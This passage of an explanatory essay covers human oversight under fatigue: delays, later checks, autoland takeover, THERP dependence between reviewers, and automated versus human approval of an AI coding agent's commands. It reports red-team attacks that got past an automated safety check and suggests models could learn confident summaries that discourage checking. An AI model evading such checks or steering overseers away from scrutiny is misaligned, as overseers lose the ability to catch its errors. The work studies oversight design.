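Delay can protect against bad answers when an action can wait. The waterworks could hold a request to change next week's cleaning schedule until the day shift arrives. It couldn't hold a request about valve 4, because cloudy water might reach the town first. Delay can also create a backlog. If the day shift starts with 60 held requests, even rested operators may soon approve them by reflex.

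How much a delay helps depends on the kind of mistake. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gives the example of someone checking their own tax return. If they wait 24 hours and redo the sums from scratch, they are unlikely to repeat an arithmetic slip. But if they misread an ambiguous instruction the first time, they will probably misread it again. Similarly, a night's sleep might help an operator spot a wrong number but not a misleading explanation.

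When an action can't wait, a later check can still limit the damage. In another of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician tests a backup generator every week and occasionally forgets to reconnect it. If nobody notices, it stays disconnected for 168 hours, until the next test. An extra check after 96 hours, which misses the mistake 5% of the time, reduces the average disconnection to roughly 100 hours. A day shift that reviewed the night's approvals could find a valve that someone had wrongly closed, but it couldn't take back contaminated water that had already reached people's taps.

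### Handover and automatic takeover

Handing the decision to a rested person deals with the impairment most directly, but a lone night operator may have nobody to call. The replacement needs time to understand the situation, and a colleague who takes over at 3:44 a.m. has six minutes and may not know about the sensor cleaning. A good handover note would give the readings and their times before the first operator's opinion, so the colleague could form their own.

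Handing control from an automated system back to a tired person is riskier. The Berlin students whose aid had been making the repairs struggled at night when they had to work without it.

When an overseer can't act at all, the system may have to take over. Garmin makes an emergency autoland system for light aircraft that chooses an airport, flies there and lands. According to The Air Current, a pilot or passenger can start it with one button. It can also start by itself after sustained use of another Garmin feature that makes the aircraft descend when cabin pressure is abnormally low.

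The system made its first landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Flying reported that the operator's chief executive said autoland had activated by itself. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* first described the pilot as incapacitated, but an update said that using autoland had been a conscious decision. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the two pilots put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system on, and King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* also says they consciously allowed the landing.

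The flight showed that autoland could land safely in a real emergency, but not that it could rescue an unconscious crew. The trigger is still a good model because it depended on cabin pressure, not on the pilots noticing their own condition. People who are short of oxygen may not realise it, as in the mask experiment, so they may not press a button in time.

Takeover needs a reliable trigger and a safe end state. Autoland can end with the aircraft on a runway, but a waterworks may have no equally safe state. Takeover is also dangerous if the system's own mistake created the problem. If the waterworks AI took control because the operator hadn't answered, it would close valve 4 based on the same bubble-affected sensor. A separate controller that used a different sensor and could only reduce the flow would be safer. Neither design would help if the operator was confused but still pressing buttons.

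### What a second reviewer adds

Requiring two people to approve an action seems to offer a large gain. If each reviewer misses 10% of wrong requests and their mistakes are independent, both will miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

In practice, a request that fools one person is more likely to fool another. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann developed for nuclear plants, has five levels of dependence between tasks. At the level called high dependence, the chance that the second reviewer misses an error that the first has missed is

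(1 + N) ÷ 2

where N is the second reviewer's usual miss rate. With N at 10%, this is (1 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.55, or 55%. The chance that both miss the error is then 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate after the first has missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 1% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 10% |

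With ten wrong requests a month, the waterworks faces 120 a year. One reviewer would miss 12 of them. Two independent reviewers would both miss about one, while two highly dependent reviewers would both miss between six and seven.

The 5.5% is an illustration, not a measurement. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that THERP's levels never had a documented basis, although safety analysts have used them for more than 40 years. The formula for high dependence assumes 50%, on a scale from 0% (independence) to 100% (complete dependence). Yang and Park estimated values from about 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions in a nuclear simulator. Each estimate rests on only one or two cases in which both actions failed, and the pairs were successive actions by student operators, not two people reviewing the same advice.

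Swain and Guttmann say dependence increases when people do their tasks close together in time and place, and when they have similar training and responsibilities. Shared stress can also raise both people's error rates. All of this applies to two valve operators on a night shift who have been awake for 20 hours and have just heard the same chlorine alarm.

Shared fatigue alone can nearly double the joint miss rate, even if the reviewers never speak. Suppose both operators are fresh on three nights out of four and miss 5% of errors, but on the fourth night both are exhausted and miss 25%. Each still misses 10% on average. Together they miss

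0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.25² = 0.0175, or 1.75%

instead of 1%, because their bad nights coincide.

Sharing an explanation can be worse. If both operators read that a "second assessment" confirms the cloudy water, both may overlook that this assessment uses the same sensor as the first. Suppose 5% of wrong requests come with an explanation that convinces everyone who reads it. If all the reviewers rely on that explanation, they will all miss at least 5% of wrong requests, however many reviewers are added.

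A second reviewer may also put in less effort because someone else has already looked. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this with an image search modelled on breast cancer screening. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching than the first inspectors did. A separate experiment without visible marks found no sign of reduced effort. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone.

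Cymek also describes less encouraging studies, which are the closest to AI oversight because the participants were monitoring automation. In two aviation studies, pairs monitoring an autopilot noticed no more failures than individuals did. In a simulated chemical plant, each member of a pair checked less than people working alone, and in one experiment the pair together checked no more than one person did.

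A useful second reviewer for valve 4 would therefore be a rested person at another site who can see the readings and maintenance log, but not the first operator's answer or the AI's explanation. That person would still depend on the cloudiness sensor unless someone on site measured the water with the hand-held meter. A second review would also take time, and two reviewers may refuse more requests that should be approved than one would. In Cymek's first experiment, pairs found more targets but also raised more false alarms.

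### Who should check routine actions?

There are two main proposals for reducing the strain of routine approvals. One is to let automated checks handle most approvals and leave people a few important decisions. The other is to redesign oversight around what people need to stay attentive and skilled.

Anthropic argues for automated checks using evidence from its coding agent. In the trial where people caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, an automated check blocked 89% of them, and it did equally well regardless of session length. It missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and people caught only six of those, so adding a human reviewer would have reduced the misses only to 110. That is a small benefit for dozens of interruptions per session, though people might do better if they saw fewer prompts.

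The company's figures from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checks. Users had chosen which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Automated checks also make mistakes. The AI safety company Apollo Research built attacks to get past the check, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the check may allow a risky action if the user's intention is unclear or if it has too little information about the user's systems. A person may know those things, for example that a folder called "old" holds the only copy of the payroll records.

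Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities it requires. People lose track of what the system is doing when they rarely have to step in, and they lose the skill to judge the work when they rarely do it themselves. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a system's failures as the system does more.

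Tired overseers' mistakes could also affect how an AI later behaves, because developers often train models on people's approvals. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, the models may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking.

Their remedies include:

- having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
- letting the agent finish a block of work, then reviewing it all at once;
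- enforcing breaks, rotating people between tasks and sharing long jobs across shifts;
- having people regularly do the work without AI;
- planting known errors, and giving people a break or retraining if they miss them.

Some of these safeguards should suit impaired overseers better than others. A scheduled break doesn't depend on a tired operator's judgement. Asking overseers to record their own view first may work less well, because an exhausted person may type anything to get past the question. Planted errors don't rely on the overseer's own sense of how tired they are, and they can be safe in live use if the system discards the planted action whatever the person answers, as it did in Anthropic's trial.

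The proposal is a position paper and doesn't test these remedies together. Much of its evidence on lost skills concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays or examining patients' colons. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, say that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that the job should use a variety of skills and feel meaningful, a view similar to that of Mitchell and colleagues.

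Although their proposals differ, Anthropic and Mitchell et al. both say that repeated prompts lead people to approve without paying attention. Both would also rather have people review a plan or finished work than every small step. Mitchell et al. also recommend automated checks where no human judgement is needed, and clear limits on what an agent may do without asking. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

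Mitchell and colleagues differ from Anthropic over what happens to people between important decisions. Anthropic's figures measure how many bad actions get through now, not whether its users will still be able to judge a high-stakes change after a year of seldom reviewing anything. Mitchell and colleagues worry about that, but they don't show that their remedies would stop as many bad actions as an automated check does. A trial could give several teams the same automated checks and randomly assign half the teams to regular practice without AI. After six months, researchers could plant errors in high-stakes changes to test whether the practice had helped. The test would be more useful if some of the errors appeared at the end of a night shift.
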